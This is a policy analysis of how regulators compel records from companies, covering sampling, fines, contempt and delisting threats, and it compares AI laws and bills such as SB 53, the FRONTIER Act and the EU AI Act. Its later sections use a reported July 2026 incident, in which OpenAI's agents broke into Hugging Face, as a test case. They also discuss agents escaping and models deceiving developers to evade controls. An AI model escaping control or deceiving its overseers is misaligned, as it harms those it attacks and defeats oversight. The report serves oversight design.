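Finding no defects in a sample of 299 reports is good evidence that fewer than 1 percent of the 20,000 are defective, but poor evidence that none are. If only one report describes an escape that managers want to hide, the sample has about a 1.5 percent chance of including it. Sampling can expose a habit of writing incomplete reports, but finding a single hidden incident usually takes a tip, an interview or an outside record.

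The formula also assumes that every record has the same chance of selection. If the company picks the 299 reports, it can leave out the bad ones, and the formula no longer applies. The regulator must draw the sample itself, after the company has handed over a complete index and can no longer change it. It should then ask for the chosen records within hours, so that nobody has time to rewrite them.

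An incomplete index does nearly as much damage. If the developer leaves 190 of the 200 defective reports off the index, 19,810 reports remain, only ten of them defective. A regulator that draws 299 of these at random has about a 14 percent chance of drawing at least one defective report, down from 95 percent, even though it sampled correctly.

Sampling only works if reviewers can recognise a defect. If they spot only half of the defective reports they read, and 1 percent of all reports are defective, a sample of 299 gives them a 78 percent chance of finding at least one. They need 598 to get back to 95 percent. Cruise's crash report would have looked fine to anyone who had not seen the video. Reviewers therefore have to compare each sampled report with a more direct record of the event, such as the original transcript or network log, preferably one that the agent involved could not have altered.

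Sampling would not have caught the error in TikTok's figures. They all came from the same faulty tracking system, so a reviewer who checked any number of them against that system would have found a match. Staff discovered the error only because the system's output looked odd, and correcting it required a different source of data.

To test whether an index is complete, the regulator has to start with incidents it knows about from victims, cloud providers and interviews, and check whether each one appears in the index. If it checks 59 incidents and all of them appear, it can be about 95 percent confident that the index omits fewer than 5 percent of incidents, provided the 59 are typical of the rest. They may well not be, because a developer that wanted to hide incidents would start with the ones that nobody outside the company had noticed.

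## Penalties and other pressure to comply

A regulator that catches a company withholding records still has to make the company hand them over. It may be able to impose a single fine or a penalty for each day of delay, ask a court to punish contempt, prosecute managers, or threaten the company's access to customers or investors. A court can also assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to the company, as in the Google cases, but a safety regulator still wouldn't know what the evidence contained.

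### Fines on Facebook and 4chan

Facebook bought Giphy, a library of short animated images, for $400 million in May 2020. In June the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, ordered Facebook to keep the businesses separate during an investigation and to report regularly on how it was complying. Facebook left much of the required information out of its reports. It challenged the order in two courts, lost in both, and still did not supply everything. In October 2021 the CMA called the refusal deliberate and fined Facebook £50.5 million, including £500,000 for twice changing its chief compliance officer without permission.

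The CMA's previous record fine for breaking such an order was £325,000, according to Simmons & Simmons' *CMA fines Facebook £50.5m* (2021). But the new fine came 16 months after the order and amounted to about five hours of Facebook's revenue that year. In February 2022 the CMA fined the company another £1.5 million for failing to tell it in advance about changes to key staff. Facebook lost more when the CMA ordered it to sell Giphy, which it did in 2023 for $53 million. The CMA (2021) announced that order six weeks after the large fine and based it on harm to competition, not on the missing reports.

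Ofcom has had less success with 4chan, an American message board. In April 2025 it demanded the site's assessment of the risks from illegal content, and it later asked for the site's worldwide revenue. 4chan provided neither. In October Ofcom fined it £20,000 and added £100 a day for up to 60 days, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025). The daily penalty totaled only £6,000 after running for the full 60 days. In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000 for breaching other duties, mostly for lacking age checks on pornography.

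The forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. A judge dismissed the case in September 2026 because American law generally protects foreign government bodies from such suits. He did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). 4chan has no presence in Britain, so Ofcom would probably need an American court's help to collect them, and American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution.

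In October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that if foreign courts obstructed it, Ofcom might have to accept that it could not recover the money. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne (2026), took this as an admission of defeat. He had answered a renewed demand for payment with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

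By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, totalling more than £7 million. Only two had paid, for a total of £135,000, according to Griffiths's letter to Parliament, *Online Safety Act* (2026). Most of Ofcom's early targets were small foreign companies, and the regulator expects larger firms with British assets to be more likely to pay.

Some companies changed their behaviour without paying their fines. LBC reported that AVS, a pornography company, had introduced age checks but had not paid its fine when Ofcom officials discussed the case. This may be because a court can order internet providers to block a site that is still breaking the law, but Ofcom cannot ask for a block merely because a fine is unpaid. Griffiths suggested that Parliament could change this. Byrne writes that 4chan is already willing to be blocked in Britain.

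Ofcom's fines for withholding information have been small compared with its fines for the underlying harm. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined another pornography provider £730,000, of which only £30,000 was for ignoring an information request. The rest was for missing age checks, which anyone can notice by visiting the site. But a regulator may need a developer's records to find out that an AI agent has escaped. If the fine were £700,000 for the escape and £30,000 for withholding the records, the developer would save money by withholding them.

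### Uber's refusal in California

In a December 2019 safety report, Uber disclosed nearly 6,000 reports of sexual assault in the United States over two years. A judge at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses Uber in the state, then ordered the company to describe each sexual misconduct claim in California from 2017 to 2019 and to give the names and contact details of witnesses, including victims. Uber refused, arguing that complying would violate the victims' privacy.

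In December 2020 the judge found that Uber had refused to comply "without any legitimate legal or factual grounds" and set a $59 million penalty, according to the Los Angeles Times (2021). The judge also recommended suspending Uber's permits if it did not pay and comply within 30 days. Uber complained that the regulator was now willing to accept records without names, yet was fining it for refusing the original order.

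Uber appealed, and the two sides reached a settlement through mediation in July 2021. Uber agreed to pay a $150,000 fine and another $9 million for safety measures and a victims' fund, and to hand over data on past incidents, Government Technology reported. The CPUC (2021) approved the deal on 2 December, almost two years after Uber published its report.

The total was less than a sixth of the original penalty, but Uber had a reasonable objection to part of the demand. The Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network, which supports survivors, was a party to the settlement. Claims Journal's *Uber to Share Sexual Assault Claims Data on Website* (2021) quotes Uber's chief legal officer as saying the settlement preserved "the privacy and agency of sexual assault survivors". It is hard to tell how much the fine contributed to the settlement, because the regulator had also threatened Uber's permits and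 softened its demand for names. The permits were worth far more to Uber than the $59 million, which was about half a percent of its 2020 revenue, because a suspension would have stopped its rides in its home state.

### Contempt and charges against managers

A court can set a penalty that grows until the company obeys. In January 2023, American prosecutors obtained a search warrant for records of Donald Trump's Twitter account. Twitter, now called X, missed the deadline because it first wanted to contest an order forbidding it to tell Trump about the warrant. Judge Beryl Howell held the company in contempt and set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling each day. Twitter complied within three days and owed $350,000.

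That was much faster than any of the fines above, but Twitter already had the records and the prosecutors had a warrant. An agency such as the FTC must first persuade a court to enforce its demand, which can take many months.

Managers can also be prosecuted under the UK's Online Safety Act. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure that it answers an information notice. If the company then commits an offence, such as ignoring the notice or knowingly giving false information, the named manager also commits an offence if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, which Taylor Wessing (2025) lists among the risks of ignoring Ofcom's demands.

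The threat of prosecution appears to be untested. In March 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked how many companies the authorities had prosecuted under the Act, and the minister's answer listed only fines (Parallel Parliament, *Online Safety Act 2023*, 2026). Prosecutors would also struggle to reach a manager who lives abroad and stays there.

In October 2022, a US jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstructing an FTC investigation and concealing a crime. A judge later sentenced him to probation. In November 2016, while the FTC was investigating an earlier data breach at Uber, Sullivan learned that hackers had stolen data on 57 million people. He arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and hid the breach from the agency. The conviction may discourage other executives from hiding a breach, but it came nearly six years after Sullivan hid this one, too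 late to help the FTC's original investigation.

### Chinese audit papers

After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including foreign auditors. Inspectors read the auditors' working papers, which record how they checked a company's accounts. According to DLA Piper (2022), Chinese authorities blocked full inspections of auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong for more than a decade, citing state secrets laws among other reasons.

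American regulators first tried negotiation and modest penalties. In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of large accounting firms for withholding documents about companies it suspected of fraud. The firms said Chinese law forbade them to hand the documents over. The PCAOB signed an agreement with Chinese authorities in 2013 on sharing documents for investigations, but it still could not conduct full inspections. In 2015 four of the firms paid the SEC $500,000 each to settle the case.

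In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. The act required the SEC to ban trading in companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not inspect, if the PCAOB found for three consecutive years that Chinese authorities were obstructing its inspections. The PCAOB made its first such finding in 2021, so the bans could have begun by early 2024, as Quartz noted.

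China started to cooperate in the second year. The PCAOB opened three investigations in March 2022, and the Chinese securities regulator began helping it obtain documents in April. That month the regulator also proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials lead on-site inspections. On 26 August the two sides signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose what to inspect, see complete working papers, keep the information it needed and interview anyone involved in an audit.

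The PCAOB then tested the agreement. More than 30 of its staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022). They chose two firms and eight audits, including some of the types China had previously treated as sensitive, such as audits of large state-owned companies. They read thousands of unredacted pages and twice took copies away. On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had complete access, which reset the three-year clock.

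#### Whether the threat of delisting was the cause

Deloitte's *PCAOB Secures Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Firms* (2022) quotes the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, as saying the access "was only possible because of the leverage" that Congress had created. She had an interest in presenting the law as a success, but the timing supports her claim. Years of negotiation and a total of $2 million from the four firms had not produced full inspections. Full access came within two years of the law, while China still had time to avoid the bans. By December 2022 the SEC had listed 173 companies as at risk, including Alibaba and Baidu, according to China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*.

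China also had other reasons to compromise. Its technology shares had fallen sharply, partly because of the government's crackdown on the industry, and officials wanted to reassure foreign investors. The delisting threat may still have contributed, because it was one of the things worrying those investors.

Two weeks before the agreement, five of the most sensitive companies announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. All five were state-owned, and they included the oil producers PetroChina and Sinopec. Their departure may also have made it easier for China to open the remaining files. But the inspectors examined audits of other state-owned companies, so China had not removed everything it considered sensitive. The threat was probably necessary, though there is no comparable case without it to prove this.

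#### Whether the access lasted

The PCAOB's access lasted beyond the initial test and led to penalties. Its inspectors returned in 2023. That May, the board published reports on the first inspections, in which it found serious deficiencies in all four audits it examined at KPMG's mainland firm and three of the four at PwC's Hong Kong firm. In November it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million after staff shared answers to internal training tests.

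At the end of 2022, Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two, and the PCAOB reassesses its access every year. If China obstructed inspections again, its companies would face the same threat sooner. The threat would have less effect if those companies no longer needed American investors.

#### Why it worked, and how it might apply to AI

The threat of a trading ban worked partly because it put pressure on the Chinese government, which controlled access to the papers. Auditors could not hand over papers that the government told them to withhold, and fining them did not change the government's mind. A ban threatened companies that mattered to the Chinese economy. The law also set a timetable that officials could not easily negotiate away, and China could halt the countdown at any time by granting access.

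Threatening market access can also work on AI developers that want the market. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy, gave users more information and control over their data, and restored the service within a month. In January 2025 the same authority asked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but did not at the time get the answers it had asked for.

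A ban also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Delisting would have harmed the companies' American shareholders, and withdrawing a widely used AI model could disrupt hospitals and businesses that rely on it. If the developer knows officials are reluctant to cause such damage, it may ignore the threat of a ban. A regulator could more believably threaten to stop the developer from releasing new models or taking new customers, while letting existing users keep their service.

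### The European Commission's powers

*Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose AI models that intentionally or negligently ignores an information request, gives a misleading answer, refuses access to a model or breaks the Act's other rules. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must send the provider preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

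The consolidated text does not set a lower maximum fine for refused requests, although Christoph gives one of 1 percent or €7.5 million. A lower maximum would reward concealment, because a provider that expected its records to prove a violation punishable by a 3 percent fine could withhold them and risk only 1 percent.

Neither Article 101 nor the Commission's July regulation lets the Commission impose a daily penalty, although both mention "periodic penalty payments". The Commission can take the length of a refusal into account when it sets a fine, but the provider won't know how much another week's delay would add.

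Under Article 5 of the July regulation, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence of a violation and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. A late reply alone would probably not be enough, but the Commission would have a much better case if the missing records concerned an agent that was still attacking hospitals.

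The regulation also gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the violation or, if the violation continues, from the day it stops. A request for information, a request for access to the model, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. Time spent in the Court of Justice does not count.

If a developer gives a misleading answer on 1 October 2026, the Commission normally has until October 2031 to fine it. If the Commission sends another request about the matter in October 2030, the deadline moves to October 2035. Further requests could extend it to October 2036 at the latest, unless a court case pauses the time limit. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period.

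These periods give the Commission time to uncover a well-hidden lie, but they do little to make it act quickly. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the EU's law on online platforms in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for restricting researchers' access to public data.

### What a penalty costs a large developer

For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the 3 percent limit is $600 million. A penalty of $250,000 a day comes to about $91 million a year, less than 0.5 percent of revenue. EU competition law allows daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily revenue, or about $2.7 million a day for this company. A penalty that doubles every day, as Twitter's did, starts lower but soon exceeds both daily amounts.

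| Daily penalty | Total after 10 days | Total after 90 days | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $2.5 million | $22.5 million | $91 million |
| 5 percent of average daily revenue | $27 million | $247 million | $1 billion |
| $50,000, doubling every day | $51 million | More than the company's yearly revenue, which it passes on day 19 | The same |

The company will compare these costs with what it gains by delaying its answer. Suppose a truthful answer would postpone a new model by three months, and the model would earn $150 million in profit each month. Withholding the answer would then gain the company $450 million. A penalty of $250,000 a day over those three months would total $22.5 million, or 5 percent of that gain.

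Even the $600 million fine may not deter a company if it is unlikely or would come years later. The present cost of a fine *F* expected with probability *p* after *t* years is *pF*/(1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *r* is the yearly return the company could earn on the money. With a return of 10 percent, a certain fine of $600 million in three years costs about $451 million today, almost exactly what the company gains from the delay. If the chance of the fine is only 20 percent, the expected cost falls to about $90 million.

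A smaller fine can therefore deter more. A $150 million fine with an 80 percent chance of being imposed in six months has an expected cost of about $114 million, more than the expected cost of the slow and unlikely $600 million fine. Similarly, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found in a 2013 review of research on crime that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the severity of the punishment.

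The calculation leaves out reputation, lawsuits and the chance that employees resign in protest, so it understates what a company risks. But it shows why the AI Office's capacity matters as well as the size of its fines. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. More investigators would raise the probability of a fine and shorten the wait for it, even if the 3 percent limit stayed the same.

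### The case against harsh penalties

High penalties can make answers worse. If a company risks a large fine for leaving something out but no penalty for sending too much, its lawyers will send everything. Staff may qualify each statement so heavily that it can't be false, which makes it less useful to the regulator. A company that finds an error in an old answer may decide admitting it is too dangerous. The law can reduce these effects by not penalizing companies that promptly correct honest mistakes, and by letting the regulator reject unsorted documents.

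Large companies also spend more on fighting when more is at stake. In October 2026 Meta challenged Ofcom's method of calculating fines from worldwide revenue in court, saying it allowed penalties at an "unprecedented level of magnitude", according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. The same month, Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, said that its head of legal was one of two people in court against 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reported that the three companies lost a challenge to Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation because they could not show that the burden was disproportionate. Even when a regulator wins, such cases take time that it could have spent on investigations.

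Some legal challenges to document demands will be justified, but a high enough penalty can deter companies from bringing them. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Ex parte Young* (1908) that a state cannot set penalties so severe that companies are afraid to test a law in court. A daily penalty that doubles during an appeal could have that effect. But if the penalty stops whenever a company appeals, every company has a reason to appeal. A judge could let a moderate daily penalty build up during the appeal, then cancel it if the company wins or made a serious argument.

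For small developers, the limit on fines under Article 101 of the AI Act is €15 million, because that exceeds 3 percent of turnover for any provider with turnover below €500 million. For a provider with €20 million, it equals nine months' revenue. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to demand that much for a late answer, but a small company's lawyers may still advise it to drop a reasonable objection. Most other fines under the Act are limited for small companies to the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover. Lawmakers could extend that rule to Article 101, but a small developer can also build a dangerous model, and the limit for a company with no revenue would be zero.

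## How current and proposed AI laws compare

By December 2026, three American states had passed laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Congress had passed none, though its members had proposed several bills. Most of these laws and bills specify what developers must report, and few let officials ask for anything else.

### The Defense Production Act reports

The first American attempt to compel information from AI developers relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law. The section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect companies' premises, take sworn testimony and require companies to keep records. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

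President Biden used the Defense Production Act in his October 2023 order to require reports on training, security and red-teaming. The order applied to companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) and to owners of very large computing clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

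Section 705 is broader than most of the AI bills that followed, since it covers records, premises and testimony. But Biden used it only to collect reports, and critics argued that Congress had written the act to secure military supplies, not to regulate software safety. No court settled the question. The reporting requirement also depended on a presidential order, which the next president could revoke.

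### Voluntary review in 2026

The federal government now reviews models by agreement with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests models that developers submit. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI security (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in practice developers now seek the administration's approval before a release, and that a White House task force, the SI Force, has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

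An executive order cannot create a general duty to produce documents unless a statute supports it. Under the voluntary review, officials therefore cannot compel a developer to hand over weights, agent logs or staff messages, or to mention a model it uses only internally. The developer also has no duty to disclose a failed test, although lying to federal officials is a crime.

A company may cooperate even without a formal demand, because the government is a large customer and can cause it problems in other ways. But when the pressure is informal, no statute requires the official to state a purpose, set a reasonable deadline or delete the material afterwards, and a company that objects has no formal demand to challenge in court.

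### State laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state the incident reports and summaries of internal risks described earlier.

California's frontier AI law requires very little in an incident report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the nature of the incident, its date, and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, but officials can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

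SB 53 grants no subpoena power of its own, but it lets the state attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. Separately, the heads of California departments, including the attorney general, have a general power to subpoena records about matters within their jurisdiction. The attorney general could use both powers to find out whether a developer kept its promises. This approach is limited because the developer decides what to promise. If its framework does not mention how it contains agents during tests, its lawyers can argue that the logs of those tests are irrelevant.

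New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that it requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law. The main difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already examines banks and insurers, so its staff know how companies answer regulators. It could use its rules to ask for more detail without waiting for the legislature.

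Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the first state law to require an independent audit. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an outsider each year to check their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The rest of the law takes effect in January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers use the extra year to build compliance programmes that also fit the California and New York laws. An auditor can learn much more than a state official who reads a summary, but if an agent escapes just after one annual audit ends, the next auditor may not examine the escape for almost a year.

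California may go further. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes the proposed Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It covers any company that has started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section*, 2026). Coverage therefore doesn't depend on release, which removes part of the problem Kwon and Casper identified with models kept in-house.

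The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on private verifiers. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department and give it "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and anything else reasonably necessary. The verifier would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not request changes of tone before the government saw it. OpenAI requested such changes to the METR and Redwood report.

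Government officials would get their information second-hand. The official in charge, an Under Secretary of Commerce, could request the full report and its supporting materials, or order an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident. But the bill gives the Under Secretary no subpoena power. If the verifier never collected an engineer's messages, the Under Secretary could not demand them from the company. The Under Secretary could narrow this gap by writing rules on what every assessment must examine.

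A developer that refused the verifier access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the list of violations that carry this penalty omits the duties to keep the supporting records for five years and to show them to officials. The list does include the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, which imposes no duty on developers, so the drafters may have cited the wrong subsection letters. The US Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce either duty, but an order would not help if the developer had already destroyed the records.

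The bill is also inconsistent about a separate yearly audit for a wider group of developers. One provision lets officials see a redacted version of the audit report on request, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication. A company could reasonably say it did not know which to follow.

Size limits create another gap. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a post about an earlier draft, noted that Safe Superintelligence, a developer with more than $3 billion in funding but no revenue, could train a very large model without telling anyone. Under the July text, such a company would have to report incidents but would be exempt from the audits and verifiers because it earns too little. The Under Secretary could raise the size limits but not lower them, even if smaller models became dangerous.

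Under the bill's strongest powers, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with penalties of up to $10 million a day and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations. The Secretary would have to show at a hearing that "adequate evidence" supported the order. An agency that depends on a verifier's files might not have that evidence when it needs to act.

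The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered, including audits that require access to weights, training data or source code. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version does not override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Other bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let the Department of Energy demand weights, code and training data. Of the laws and proposals compared here, it names the artifacts most clearly, and its list also includes details of a model's architecture, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, while the FRONTIER Act sets a maximum fine.

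The bill is meant to test models before they go on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under the text on congress.wiki, officials would also use the results to draft a permanent system of standards and possibly licences. The focus on testing explains why the bill names weights and code, which a tester needs, but not the messages and minutes that an investigator would need to learn why managers ignored a warning.

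Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Under licensing, officials can obtain information without a subpoena by withholding approval if they are not satisfied, as American regulators did with Volkswagen. The threat is less effective if the developer has no plans to release the model.

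The SAFE AI Act has House sponsors from both parties. Its outline includes incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, and would leave states free to go further (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A later discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which Hashim and colleagues count among its main differences from the other bills. That would be closer to having resident inspectors at nuclear plants than any other American proposal. But most of the measures would start only after 18 months.

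Another draft, which Senate negotiators were working on in September, would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The duty of care would affect which documents a regulator can demand, because a court judges relevance against the law under investigation. Almost any record of how a company handled a known danger is relevant to whether it took reasonable care, while far fewer are relevant to whether it followed its own published framework.

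### Seven questions

The cases in earlier sections suggest seven questions to ask of an AI law. The table applies them to the state laws, the two most detailed federal bills and the EU's AI Act.

| | State laws | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the artifacts? | No | Only in general terms, and for verifiers | Yes, including weights, code and training data | Source code in the Act, and weights in the July regulation |
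| Does it reach models used only internally? | Yes in California and New York, through risk summaries | Yes | Doubtful, because its ban applies only on release | Disputed |
| Must companies make and keep records? | Safety frameworks and reports | Those, and assessments with their supporting records | No | Technical documentation |
| Can anyone inspect and interview? | No officials, though Illinois requires a private audit from 2028 | Verifiers can, but officials cannot | No | Officials can evaluate a model but have no general right to enter premises |
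| Does it settle privilege and confidentiality? | California keeps reports out of public-records requests but does not address privilege | It exempts assessments from federal information requests but does not address privilege | It allows classified testing but does not address privilege | It has detailed confidentiality rules but does not address privilege |
| What is the penalty? | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | Up to $1 million a day for most violations | At least $1 million a day | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
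| Is there a fast route to a court? | No | Only for emergency orders | No | The Commission can fine without a court, but not by the day |

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law, so its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement and Ofcom can compel information only for online safety.

None of these laws and bills addresses privilege, so they all leave open who may see a safety test that lawyers ordered. They also don't require companies to keep complete agent logs for a fixed period. The FRONTIER Act protects the records that support an assessment, but a company could delete a log before the verifier knew it existed.

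The state penalties are too small to influence a large developer's decision. A $1 million penalty is 0.005 percent of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. If that company stood to gain $450 million by delaying an answer for 90 days, as in the earlier example, a single violation under the FRONTIER Act would cost it at most $90 million. Prosecutors could raise the total by treating each refusal as a separate violation. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* suggests a daily penalty of $1 million or 0.1 percent of annual revenue, whichever is greater. This company would owe $20 million a day, or $1.8 billion over the 90 days, which is four times its gain from the delay.

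### The July 2026 breach as a test

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, SB 53 was the only American frontier AI law in force, and it might not have required OpenAI to report the breach. The law counts loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no public evidence that the breach hurt anyone. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that the breach did not meet these conditions.

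The FRONTIER Act's definition is better because it includes any loss of control. But the Act doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer might still argue that agents told to practise hacking were following instructions in the wrong place.

The table shows what officials could have obtained if every law and bill had been fully in operation by July.

| Law or bill | What would have arrived unasked | What officials could have compelled | Timing |
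|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | An incident report, if the breach met the definition, and a later summary of internal risks | Records showing whether OpenAI had followed its framework, through the attorney general's general subpoena power | Within 15 days for a report, and longer for a subpoena |
| New York's RAISE Act | An incident report, if the breach met its definition | Whatever the new office's rules required | Within 72 hours for a report |
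| Illinois's SB 315 | Findings about the breach in the next annual audit | Little under the audit duty itself | Up to a year or more |
| FRONTIER Act | An incident report | An extra assessment, then its full supporting materials | Within 72 hours for the report, and probably weeks for the assessment |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Nothing about the breach | The escaped model's weights, code and training data, if the department needed them for its tests | On request |
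| MONITOR Act | Information in an application to release the model | Further answers, as a condition of approval | When OpenAI wanted to release the model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | An incident report | Whatever the government's evaluators inside OpenAI were entitled to see | Possibly the same day |
| EU AI Act | A report of a serious incident, if the Act covered the breach | Logs, test results and messages, and access to the model if the answers fell short | From 2 August, when the Commission's powers began |

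If the Biden order had survived, it would have given the government information about OpenAI's red-teaming and security before the breach, but not a log of what the agents did.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have improved on what happened. A licensed verifier would already have known OpenAI's systems and would have had a legal duty to assess its safeguards, which were outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation. But even if Congress had passed the bill on the day its sponsors introduced it, the first routine assessment might not have begun until 2028. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

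Officials used older laws to demand documents. States relied on their consumer protection statutes, as Alabama did in its August subpoena, and the FTC sent its own demands in October. These laws let officials compel almost any document relevant to a deceptive practice. They are harder to apply when an AI agent escapes, because an official has to connect the escape to something the company told its customers.

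### The case for narrow powers

Compelled access takes up engineers' time, even at a company that can easily afford an auditor. The engineers who can explain a failure are often the ones who should be fixing it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would undergo a yearly audit and an assessment at least every six months. They would have 14 days to answer each assessment and seven to answer any supplementary report. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes industry critics of an earlier draft, who objected to its "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements".

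Every recipient of a report could leak it. The FRONTIER Act would let any state attorney general sign up to receive reports, and doesn't make clear whether they would always get the redacted version. If 20 states signed up, 20 more offices would hold documents about the weak points in a developer's defences. The bill exempts assessments from the federal freedom-of-information law but does not mention state freedom-of-information laws.

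Broad powers are also easier to abuse. An official who can license models can punish a developer for its politics by delaying its application for three months. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, could issue an emergency order even if the Under Secretary disagreed. For up to 45 days, a court could not review a provisional order unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the Commerce Department would conduct it.

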